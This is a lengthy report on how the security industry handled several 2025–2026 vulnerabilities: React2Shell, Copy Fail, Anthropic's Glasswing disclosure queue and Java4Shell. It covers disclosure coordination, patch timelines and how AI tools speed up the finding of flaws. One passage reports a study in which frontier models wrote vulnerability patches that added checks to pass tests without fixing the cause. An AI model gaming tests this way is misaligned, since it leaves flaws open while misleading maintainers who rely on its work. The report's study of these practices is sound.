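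Only customers on the older software with Cloudflare's managed firewall rules switched on lost service, so the outage hit people who had accepted the protection. A similar outage on 18 November had lasted about two hours and ten minutes and also started with a security change that reached the whole network at once. Cloudflare acknowledged that the safeguards it planned after that outage would have helped, but it had not finished installing them.

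Two weeks later Cloudflare announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to stop single changes from spreading so widely. One part of the plan is to let traffic through unchecked, instead of blocking it, when a configuration file is faulty. That would have kept the affected sites online on 5 December, but it would also have left them without a filter in the week attackers were looking for them. Cloudflare expects to let customers of some services choose between the two. A 25-minute outage was probably better than strangers running code on the same servers, but the emergency did not require turning off a test tool everywhere at once.

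### From 77,000 addresses to 19,000 victims

Counts of vulnerable systems in the first week varied widely. On 8 December, ThaiCERT's *“React2Shell” Vulnerability Actively Exploited; Over 77,000 Servers at Risk Worldwide* (2025) reported more than 77,000 unpatched internet addresses and at least 30 compromised organisations. The same day, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, counted over 165,000 addresses and 644,000 domains. Cyber Security News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability* explains that the larger number came from better scanning, so it does not mean the problem was growing. It may also overstate the danger, since Davidson warned that scanners could not always tell whether a hosting company was protecting a site that ran a vulnerable version.

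About a week after the patch, half of the exposed systems Wiz could see were still vulnerable, according to CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims*. Operators had fixed at least half of the sites vulnerable to Heartbleed within two days, though the two studies measured different groups. Kelly Shortridge of Fastly, another content-delivery company, was surprised that some security teams dismissed the flaw, and said others were startled to learn they had it. CISA brought its deadline for federal agencies forward from 26 to 12 December.

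On 11 December React (2025) announced two more flaws, which researchers had found while trying to break the first patch. Neither let an attacker run code, but the patched versions still had both, so operators who had patched promptly had to update again. Cloudflare also lists a flaw left by an incomplete fix for one of the two.

Few victims were known at first. Palo Alto Networks had confirmed more than 50 affected organisations by about 10 December and more than 60 by the middle of the month. These figures are minimums, because a security company can only confirm the cases it learns about. Attacks continued after news coverage declined. In April 2026 Cisco's research team described a single automated campaign that had taken over at least 766 machines, according to AlgeriaTech.

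The newest measure of how many servers remained unpatched is also a count of victims. On 30 November 2026, about a year after Davidson's report, *React2Keys*, by the security company CloudSEK, described a largely automated, AI-assisted operation that had stolen more than 50,000 passwords, access keys and other secrets from over 19,000 victims, which CloudSEK linked to more than 400 organisations. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) counts the 19,000 as machines and gives 9 to 19 November as the main run. If that is right, at least 19,000 servers were still open to attack eleven months after the patch, and the total must be larger because one attacker will not have found them all.

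Some of those servers may have been new. The attacker checked public records of website certificates every three minutes and so could probe a server within minutes of its going online. This suggests that people were still setting up sites with the old versions, as also happens with Log4j. The attacker also planted a login key that keeps working after the owner patches.

### Is this still a distributed response?

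None of the main participants could give the others orders. Meta could not make Cloudflare block anything, and Vercel had to pay strangers to attack its firewall. Davidson and Mayer worked for neither Meta nor Vercel and could have sold what they found. Volunteers and rival companies scanned the internet, corrected fake exploits and reported holes in filters without anyone assigning them the work. In that sense the response was distributed, as it was for Heartbleed.

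The power to protect other people's systems was much more concentrated. Cloudflare can put a rule in front of a huge number of websites within seconds, without asking their owners. No government agency could do as much for private companies in this case. Cloudflare has something close to command inside its own network, which explains most of the speed and also how one engineer's routine change could take so many sites down together at 08:47. When thousands of operators each install their own patch, some will make mistakes, but not all at the same time.

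A few hosting companies had already set much of the pace of the Heartbleed repair, but by 2025 the large companies were acting before the announcement and had a filter ready. They could do this because so few people needed to know about the flaw that it stayed secret for four days.

They could protect only their own customers, though, and had no reason to do more. Nobody had a comparable interest in the servers that React2Keys found a year later. Even the fast part of the response depended on people who happened to know one another, and Tariq told CyberScoop that the industry had to find "a more sustaining way" to organise it.

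## Copy Fail, 2026: a patch existed for four weeks and most users did not have it

Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, became public on 29 April 2026. The kernel's developers had put the fix into their public code on 1 April, but most Linux distributions had not passed it on to users because nobody had told them that this change mattered more than the others. Before React2Shell became public, by contrast, the people preparing its fix had briefed the big hosting companies, which had filters ready.

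Copy Fail let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. A 2017 kernel change had exposed nearly every distribution since. An attacker needed a way onto the machine first, so a laptop with one user was in little danger. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) warns about machines that many people share, such as cloud notebook services and servers that automatically test code sent in by strangers. The attack altered a program only in memory. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) points out that tools that check files on disk would therefore miss it.

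### From report to exploit

Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found the flaw in about an hour of scanning with Xint Code, the company's AI tool. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* and UCLA agree on the main dates. The dates 27 March and 25 April come from the oss-security mailing list.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw to the kernel's security team |
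| 27 March | A message on a public kernel mailing list mentions "page-cache exposure", the heart of the problem |
| 1 April | The fix enters the main version of the kernel |
| 22 April | The kernel's CVE team assigns an identifier |
| 25 April | The CVE team gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 |
| 29 April | Theori publishes a website about the flaw, with a working exploit |
| 1 May | CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue and cites active exploitation |
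| 6 May | CERT/CC notifies vendors |

The kernel's developers took nine days from report to patch, slower than OpenSSL with Heartbleed but faster than Apache with Log4Shell. The first exploitation came four weeks after the kernel's fix, but Ubuntu 24.04 users had no time to patch because the exploit came out before there was an update for them to install.

UCLA relayed a report of attacks on 30 April. According to Borecraft (2026), Microsoft had seen only preliminary testing by early May and expected more within days. The same page gives 15 May, two weeks after CISA's listing, as the deadline for federal agencies to patch.

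### Who had an update on 29 April

On Xint Code's *Copy Fail* website, Theori told readers to update their kernels and said most major distributions were shipping the fix. It made a similar claim in a press statement, and CyberScoop reported that the major distributions had issued patches before the announcement.

CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")*, dated 30 April 2026, lists Ubuntu 20.04 to 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023 and SUSE's enterprise edition as having no fix, and Red Hat's status as unknown. Theori had tested its exploit on products from those four suppliers. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst at Tharros Labs, complained in *Dangerous New Linux Exploit Gives Attackers Root Access to Countless Computers* that Theori had told people to install vendors' patches without checking whether any of the four had one.

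CERT-EU went slightly too far in concluding that no distribution had shipped a fix. The article that quotes Dormann lists Arch Linux and Fedora among those that had, and CERT-EU itself noted that Ubuntu 26.04 was not affected. On the day of the announcement, Sam James, who works on the Gentoo distribution, wrote that the fix was in kernel versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0, and in nothing older than 6.18 (quoted in Rainbolt, 2026, *CVE-2026-31431*). Distributions that follow the newest kernels had therefore picked it up in a routine update, perhaps without noticing.

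Most servers run older kernels. A distribution such as Red Hat Enterprise Linux stays on one version for years and copies selected fixes back into it (backporting). Nobody had released a backport of this fix. The kernel project released a corrected version of 6.12 on 30 April, and Debian sent its users a package less than nine hours later. *Debian alert DLA-4560-1 (kernel)* (Hutchings, 2026) announced the update for Debian 11, which uses a still older kernel, on 2 May. People who run Linux inside Windows had to wait for Microsoft's monthly update on 12 May. The four weeks were lost because the people who could have backported the fix did not know it was urgent. Debian's speed once it had the fix suggests that delivery did not cause the delay.

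The stopgap had problems too. Theori suggested switching off the vulnerable part of the kernel, and CERT-EU repeated the advice. But James, citing the security researcher Brad Spengler, noted that the suggested command did not work on some common enterprise kernels, which have that part built in. On 8 May CERT/CC published a method for those kernels, but it required a reboot. Rainbolt found several programs with code that relied on the feature, including a Bluetooth tool and a disk encryption tool, although he had not managed to make any of them malfunction.

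Even people whose distribution had an update could struggle to get it. FOSS Force's *Linux’s Big Bad ‘Copy Fail’ Security Exploit* (2026) describes failed attempts to refresh the update manager on Linux Mint, which is based on Ubuntu, while somebody was flooding Ubuntu's servers with traffic.

### Who should have told the distributions?

Theori did much of what a careful finder does. It reported the flaw privately, waited until the kernel had a fix and a CVE identifier, and then published. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026) quotes Brian Pak of Theori, who wrote that the company had given the kernel's security team a fully working exploit and had since learned that such details do not automatically reach the distributions.

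Theori could have told the distributions itself. Their private mailing list has a 14-day cap, so a message at any time from 15 April would have been within the rules, but Theori did not send one. Dormann called the company's coordination "absolutely terrible". Its public advice to install updates is also hard to defend, because checking four vendors' pages would have shown that the updates were missing. Pak and his colleague Andrew Wesie discussed the disclosure on a podcast in May. The host summed it up as "mistakes were made and lessons learned" in the notes to Wilson (2026), *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*.

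Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, did not blame the finders for bypassing his own project's list. He thought that the kernel's and the list's instructions together discouraged researchers from using the list. He also recalled that Qualys, another security company, had announced in March that it would report future kernel flaws only to the kernel's team. Qualys had found the list useful because the list's members tested patches and prepared updates in advance, but it could no longer reconcile the two groups' very different policies.

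Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, responded for the kernel team in *CVE-2026-31431* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026). He wrote that the team is not allowed to warn anyone ahead of time, because it would then have to warn everyone. He said legal and government agencies had agreed to let the team operate only under this policy. A few days later, in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026), he asked what the team could have done better. He said it constantly receives reports of flaws that give a local user extra powers, and that this one stood out only after Theori had published its exploit "to show off their tool".

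Kroah-Hartman described the security team's job as finding the right developer and getting a fix into Linus Torvalds's main version, after which "our role is over". The team has existed since 2005 and has worked this way for almost all of that time. When somebody asked him, six weeks after Theori's report, whether it had come with an exploit, he did not remember, because hundreds or thousands of other reports had arrived since.

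A separate group of volunteers assigns the CVE identifiers, usually about a month after a fix appears in a release. According to Kroah-Hartman, the two groups do not coordinate and do not need to. He advises users to install the latest kernel release, which contains every known fix.

That advice would have protected anyone able to move to version 6.18 or later. It did not help an organisation that installed every update to an older version, because the kernel project's updates to those versions did not contain the fix. Companies stay on old versions, and distributions sell support for them, because a big jump can break working systems.

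### One score among 168

Kroah-Hartman first suggested that the distributions had been given a signal, since Copy Fail was one of the few flaws his team had scored for severity. Solar Designer counted the scores and found that the team had rated 168 flaws on 25 April, most of them obscure, with scores from 7.1 to 9.8. Copy Fail's score of 7.8 did not stand out. Kroah-Hartman apologised for a "snarky" reply but asked what else the team could do if people ignored the scores.

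The public entry for the flaw was no clearer. Its description, which Shepherd (2026) quoted in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, is a developer's technical note about undoing an old optimisation and does not mention that an ordinary user could take over the machine. Kroah-Hartman replied that the CVE team copies these notes automatically because there are so many, and accepts corrections from anyone. James criticised the reasoning given for the score, which discussed possible tampering with encrypted data. By then the security team had held a working exploit for a month. Kroah-Hartman answered that the CVE team does not follow the public mailing lists and that nobody is obliged to tell it when an exploit is coming.

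His argument about equal treatment is a reasonable defence for not sending private warnings. It does not explain the empty CVE entry, because a plain description there would have reached everyone at the same moment, three weeks after the fix was public. Attackers would have read it too, but the distributions would have had a week to act before the exploit appeared, and Debian needed less than a day.

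Shepherd thought that Theori had handled the disclosure badly but that the kernel's process made such a failure likely. Finders have to work out whom to tell, watch for the fix, request an identifier if they want one quickly, and decide whether to warn the distributions. The kernel's instructions include a warning, in capital letters, not to contact the distributions' list before reading its rules. Shepherd called this off-putting. Kroah-Hartman replied, "Great, that's the intention!" He thinks the list causes more trouble than it is worth.

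### Two habits that don't fit together

Jeff Kaufman's essay *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, published nine days after Copy Fail became public, describes the two approaches to vulnerabilities that were both involved in this case. Coordinated disclosure ends with a loud announcement so that everybody installs the patch. Kernel developers who follow the "bugs are bugs" tradition make no such announcement, because they reason that almost any kernel bug might help some attacker, so users should install all the fixes.

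Either practice can protect people if everyone involved follows it. Theori let the kernel developers fix the flaw quietly, then publicized it as though the fix had already reached users. The distributions therefore got neither the private warning that coordinated disclosure usually includes nor the silence that the kernel's method depends on.

The quiet method makes defenders' work harder even when nobody makes an announcement. Willy Tarreau, who works on the kernel and maintains other software, wrote on the day of the disclosure that he had begun removing unneeded details from the notes on his fixes. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian replied that this also hides security fixes from distributions, which don't have time to study every change to every project and do miss some.

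Hyunwoo Kim tried the alternative within days, in the case Kaufman's essay discusses. Kim saw that the Copy Fail fixes were not enough and found two related flaws, together called Dirty Frag. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Kim reported the flaws to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the kernel's public networking mailing list. On 7 May Kim sent the details and an exploit to the distributions' private list. The embargo was to last until 12 May, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

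It lasted a few hours, because an outsider had spotted the public fix and published an exploit for one of the flaws the same day. The distributions then agreed that Kim should release everything, and a day later one of the two flaws still had no patch.

So the distributions got the kind of warning they had not received for Copy Fail, and it did them little good. The earlier omission still mattered, because the circumstances were different. Dirty Frag's fix had been public for a week while many people were looking for another Copy Fail, and Spengler had publicly pointed out the resemblance. Copy Fail's fix had drawn no comment for four weeks, and a warning in mid-April would probably have given the distributions time to prepare.

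AI makes quiet fixes easier to spot. Kaufman gave three models the change that fixed one of Kim's flaws and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three immediately identified it as one. When he gave them only the code, without the developer's note, Gemini 3.1 Pro classed it as certainly a security patch, ChatGPT 5.5 as probably one and Claude Opus 4.7 as probably not. He ran each test once, without a control group, and warns against using the results to compare the models. Still, Tarreau's shorter notes may hide fixes from busy distributions better than from an attacker who has a model read every change. Kaufman tentatively favours very short embargoes that shrink further over time, since long ones make a flaw seem less urgent than it is and keep people who could help from working on it.

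### What has changed

The kernel's developers revised their reporting rules within weeks, mostly because of the number of reports they were receiving. On 3 May, Tarreau proposed new text to separate security bugs from ordinary ones. Torvalds wanted to go further, and on 6 May he proposed that any security bug found by AI should simply be public (Peisach 2026, *Documentation*). The documentation he merged in mid-May includes such a rule (Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*; Slashdot, *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*). The kernel's private security list is now meant for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users.

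Copy Fail was urgent and easy to exploit, but Theori found it with AI, so the new rule would have required it to be public from 23 March, nine days before there was a fix. The distributions would have learned of the flaw at the same time as attackers, and would still have had to pick the report out from all the others. None of the published accounts of the new rules mentions a duty to warn the distributions.

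After Dirty Frag, kernel maintainers also proposed an emergency kill switch so that administrators would not have to wait for a patch, according to a press report quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*. Such a switch could have helped administrators on 29 April if their kernels had the vulnerable part built in.

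## Flaws found with AI in 2026: Anthropic's disclosure queue and Java4Shell

A company found Copy Fail with an AI tool. Three weeks before that flaw became public, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had started looking for flaws on a far larger scale. By 2 November 2026 its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Most were waiting for somebody to check or repair them, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629. Two weeks later Oracle, the company behind Java, patched a flaw that the security firm Calif had found with AI in about an hour. Oracle took 24 days to repair it, and then a great many organisations had to work out where they were running Java.

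### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 companies and other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. It had not released the model to the public because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

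Outsiders can see little of what the partners found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in a single release while testing the model. But a company can patch its own product without mentioning who found the flaw, and Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

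Anthropic (2026) describes its process for open-source software on a public dashboard. The model produces candidates, which may be real flaws or mistakes. Anthropic passes some to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the problem, judges its severity and, if the flaw is real, writes a report for the maintainers. It sends others straight to maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers have asked for everything it has. Anthropic's policy is to make the details public after 90 days, the usual limit in the industry. If a patch comes sooner, it waits about 45 days from the patch so that users can install it.

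Anthropic also publishes a ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows little more than a hash, a code computed from the finding's details. The code doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that they match. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". The ledger partly addresses that complaint, since Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding later, but it doesn't help anyone judge the thousands of findings whose details are still secret.

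### How many flaws have people fixed?

The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from dashboard figures quoted in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Patrick Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

| Date in 2026 | Candidates found | Reported to maintainers | Known patches |
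|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596, to 281 projects | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087, to 680 projects | 629 |

Garrity came to a much lower figure in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only the 217 findings that the ledger marks as fixed, and Garrity called the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that the ledger did not mark as fixed. Poireault puts these at almost 13% of the flaws in the ledger that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn, but they are 92% of those and 13% of all the candidates.

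Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's count with the dashboard. Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since released a fix for, whether or not they answered the report, so it is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. The choice of count matters most for the trend. Garrity wrote that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September, but the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over the same two months.

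Even the larger number needs careful interpretation. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count: most reports were only weeks old, some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, and the people fixing the flaws were already overworked. The age of the reports is still a factor, since Anthropic sent more than half of them after early September, but it can't explain everything. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later, well past the 90 days.

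Some of the reports never needed a patch. Anthropic sent 1,129 of the first 1,596 without an outside check, and an unchecked report may describe a harmless bug or no bug at all. A low patch rate can therefore mean slow maintainers, silent fixes or bad reports, and the dashboard does not separate the three.

### Too few people to check and repair

Anthropic argued in May that progress on security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Its figures support this. By 2 November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about 17% of the total, and confirmed 6,009 of them, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest will have been duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, and Anthropic may have sent others directly. Still, it acknowledged that many confirmed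 flaws were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them. In May the queue held 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity.

Maintainers then needed two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Maintainers were also getting a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

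In the spring Mythos produced five "confirmed" findings in curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. After hours of checking, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg and his colleagues were left with one flaw of low severity. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a single automated email from Anthropic on 5 November that listed 45 flaws and 23 ordinary bugs. The project had asked for unchecked reports. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of them within days. It had rejected 19 of those as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess nine.

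Garrity thinks such results undermine Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real. But that figure covers only findings reviewed by the outside firms, which gave priority to the most serious candidates. Claude had rated 44 of curl's 45 flaws as low severity and the other as medium. Anthropic also counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers will probably never fix it. The 94.2% is therefore a fair guide to how often the model's findings are genuine mistakes in the code, but a poor one to how often a maintainer will welcome the report.

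Claude is weaker at rating severity. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A maintainer who sorted reports by Claude's ratings would find nearly all of them marked urgent.

Many reports also repeated one another. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November. He read the increase as proof of his earlier warning that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic held them back, but under Anthropic's definition it is not evidence of that. In November the company discovered that it had reported many duplicates, and it stopped counting them. This probably explains why its total of unchecked reports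 fell from nearly 5,000 in early October to 3,225 on 2 November. If so, maintainers had received more than a thousand reports of bugs that Anthropic was also reporting to them under another entry.

Repair went much faster where one organisation did all the work. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool that businesses could use to scan their own code, they patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 by about the same date. Anthropic says this is because the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and private coordination between strangers. That seems right, although no outsider has checked the quality of those 2,100 patches.

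In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious, complicated flaws, including Copy Fail. They varied the instructions, the tools and the accuracy of the information they gave the models. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and changed nothing else about how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but didn't fix the cause. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so models may do better on simpler flaws, and newer models may also do better. For now, a maintainer who gets a patch with a report still has to understand both.

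### Attempts to shorten the queue

Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation's security fund, to help maintainers sort and process reports. Alpha-Omega had paid for work on 14 projects in a year, while Anthropic's reports alone went to 680, so funding on that scale can reach only a few of the projects that need help.

On 8 October the company also tried to get around its review bottleneck by opening OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and sends the results to its maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had over 29,000 candidate flaws, had reviewed about 6,000, and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The maintainers then do the checking, which is Garrity's main objection. The service is voluntary, however, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*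 (2026) warns that many projects already have more reports than they can handle. It recommends the service only to projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which are probably the projects that need it least.

Cornelißen favours the opposite approach. He runs a small AI-assisted search and checks every finding, which has limited him to reporting 120 flaws to 15 projects. Each report includes a demonstration that the maintainer can reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. He averages eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference. His sample is tiny and he is describing his own work, but the result suggests that an hour of checking by the finder is worth more than an hour of checking by the maintainer.

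The number of people searching for flaws keeps growing. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for security professionals into a system with three levels of access. The experts Todd quotes welcomed faster discovery but still saw repair as the bottleneck.

### Is an embargo worth keeping if a machine found the flaw?

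Many developers now expect that if one person finds a flaw with AI, others soon will. The Linux kernel's developers therefore treat bugs found with AI as already public, and GNOME and the Perl security group prefer shorter embargoes, while Anthropic has kept the 90-day disclosure period.

The evidence for quick rediscovery is real but patchy. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, at a time when the ledger listed 202 as fixed. The duplicates he cited in November don't count as further evidence, because they were Anthropic's own. Stenberg wrote that if curl had not asked for its 45 reports, someone else would probably have found the flaws and reported them separately. He may well be right, but he was talking about people who report flaws, and nobody knows how often attackers find the same flaws and keep quiet.

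Stenberg's project, curl, chose a compromise. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced that from 26 October, anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity must report it in public, while high and critical ones stay private. The only reason the project gave was the large number of reports. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity, so the change moves most of the work out of the private channel and lets outsiders help assess and fix those flaws. The rule depends on someone judging severity correctly before a flaw is published. The usual error, at least for Claude, is to rate a flaw too high, which does little harm because it only keeps the flaw private longer than necessary. A finder in doubt can still report privately and let the project decide.

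The strongest case against long secrecy concerns Anthropic's queue, which public debate tends to confuse with the embargo. Maintainers can work on a flaw during an embargo, but they don't yet know about the flaws in the queue. That delay gives nobody time to prepare, and each week adds to the chance that someone else finds the flaw. Publishing the whole queue would be worse because it would give attackers tens of thousands of leads that no maintainer has seen. For serious flaws, sending unchecked reports to willing maintainers is a reasonable compromise. For minor ones, curl's rule looks better than a 90-day secret that creates paperwork for everybody.

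### The year's total

By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE identifiers to Anthropic, only about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 up to then. At that pace, about 109,000 would be published over the full year.

If attackers used just 1% of those, that would be nearly 1,100 flaws, or about three a day. Operators would have to pick them out from the rest, usually before anyone knew which ones they were.

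VulnCheck had seen attackers use two of Anthropic's 442, or about 0.5%. Garrity took this as a sign that the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated. But the low rate could equally mean that private reporting worked, or that attackers had not yet got round to flaws whose details had only recently come out.

### Java4Shell: a crash that nobody recognised

Java4Shell is a flaw in the Java runtime, the program that runs software written in Java. The runtime has a special routine, written to save time, for decoding Base64, a common way of representing data as text that websites use in logins and file uploads. On some recent Intel and AMD processors, a malformed message made this routine write data outside the memory set aside for it. Usually the program then crashed, but an attacker who had prepared carefully could take control of the server, in some products without a password.

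CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026), by a company that sells protection against such attacks, supplies most of these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | A user of Temurin, a free version of Java, publicly reports unexplained crashes |
| 8 September | A developer with the username albertnetymk traces the cause |
| 24 October | Calif reports the flaw to Oracle |
| 17 November, 21:00 UTC | Oracle releases the patch; Calif publishes its account the same day, and CISA urges immediate patching |
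| 18 November | Temurin releases its update; a second program that crashes vulnerable servers appears on GitHub |
| 19 November | Security companies have reported the first probes and attempted attacks |
| 27 November | CISA's KEV catalogue still does not list the flaw |

Oracle patched the flaw 24 days after it was reported to the company, which was slower than Apache's 16 days with Log4Shell but quick by the standards of most vendors. The patch came 161 days after the first public report that Java was crashing, and ten weeks after the cause was discovered.

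Calif's Quang Luong needed about an hour to find the flaw with OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, and two more to build a working exploit. Calif put the total cost at under $200. Oracle credited both Luong and albertnetymk, presumably the Albert Yang named in *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026). Greig places Yang at Calif, but that seems doubtful because he traced the cause six weeks before Calif's report. If he worked separately, at least two parties had understood the same mistake within seven weeks of each other. No source reports an attack before the patch, so the flaw seems to have stayed secret despite being rediscovered.

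### Getting the patch to every copy of Java

Unlike Copy Fail, Java4Shell came with prominent warnings. US and South Korean authorities and the Chinese company Tencent all urged organisations to patch, according to CP24's *AI discovered a critical flaw in a widely used programming language* (2026). But Oracle's patch was part of an update that covered 652 flaws across its products, according to Otto's *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (2026).

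Operators then had the same difficulty as with Log4j, because many products come with their own copy of Java and updating the copy the operator installed is not enough. CISA told organisations to search their inventories for Java inside other companies' software as well. Cisco, Elastic, Red Hat and Siemens published details of how the flaw affected them, and some were still working on fixes on 19 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*). The rush to publish suggests that most product makers had little or no warning, whereas Meta and Vercel had briefed the big hosting companies before React2Shell became public.

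The flaw affects Java 17 and later, and Oracle's faster edition of Java 8, on processors with a particular feature. Ordinary Java 8 and 11 are safe, and so are servers with ARM processors. Still, CrowdSec notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out affected machines. Calif's list of products that it could break into without a password includes Keycloak, which handles logins for other systems, and Jenkins, which many companies use to build and release their software. An intruder in either could then reach many other systems.

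### Critical or merely high?

Calif scored the flaw 9.2 out of 10, which counts as critical, and Oracle scored it 8.1, which counts as high. They used different versions of the scoring system, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they also disagreed about the risk. Oracle rated the attack as highly complex. Calif agreed that no single exploit works everywhere and that each product may need different steps, but it in effect disputed how reassuring that difficulty was, since AI agents had built most of its later exploits almost unaided.

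Calif's argument is stronger for an operator deciding how fast to patch. The difficulty of exploiting a flaw protects people mainly by slowing attackers down, and here skilled researchers overcame it in a few hours for less than $200. Gal Elbaz of Oligo Security told Otto that the barriers were "clearly surmountable", although he agreed that not every Java application is vulnerable. Oracle's score better describes what an ordinary criminal could do on the day the patch came out.

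### No mass exploitation by 30 November

GreyNoise, watchTowr and Cloudflare had seen probes or attempted attacks by 19 November, within a day and a half of the patch. Kovacs reported that nobody had confirmed a successful attack. CrowdSec dates the first attempt it saw to 24 November, when a scanner that identified itself by the flaw's name probed four machines. Its public tracker had shown exploitation from 18 November and "rapid escalation" by the 20th, but CrowdSec applied those labels before it corrected its detection rule, and they probably reflect harmless traffic. From 25 to 29 November, the machines running the corrected rule reported a single match, from a Microsoft address that CrowdSec considers safe. More than 16,000 machines were running the rule by the end of that period.

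CrowdSec earns money when people worry about attacks, so its finding that there were hardly any is fairly credible. Its sensors would catch broad scanning but could miss an attacker who chose only a few targets, and five days is a short period.

Java4Shell differs greatly from React2Shell, where one specially written request worked against nearly any vulnerable site and a working exploit was public about 30 hours after the patch. The public exploits for Java4Shell only crash a server, which earns a criminal nothing. Calif withheld the exploits that take control of a server until users had had a chance to upgrade. Anyone else has to build their own for each product, and the target must also have the right processor.

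CrowdSec released its first filter rule about 14 hours after the patch, and just over 15,000 of its customers' systems had installed it by 23 November. But the researcher samczsun showed that a Java program can also be exploited when it connects to a malicious server, and a filter on incoming traffic would not stop that kind of attack.

On 2 December, Paganini (2026) was still explaining in *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* what security teams needed to check. The applications at risk included Jenkins and Confluence, a widely used company wiki.

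## What governments did where they could give orders or keep secrets

When Log4Shell became public in December 2021, CISA urged everyone to patch but could order only federal civilian agencies to do so. Delays like the four weeks in which most Linux users had no update for Copy Fail raise the question of whether an authority with more power would have been faster. Governments have had such power in a few places. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly knew of a dangerous Windows flaw for years and could have told Microsoft at any time. CISA sets patching deadlines for federal agencies, and China and the EU require companies to report certain flaws to the authorities.

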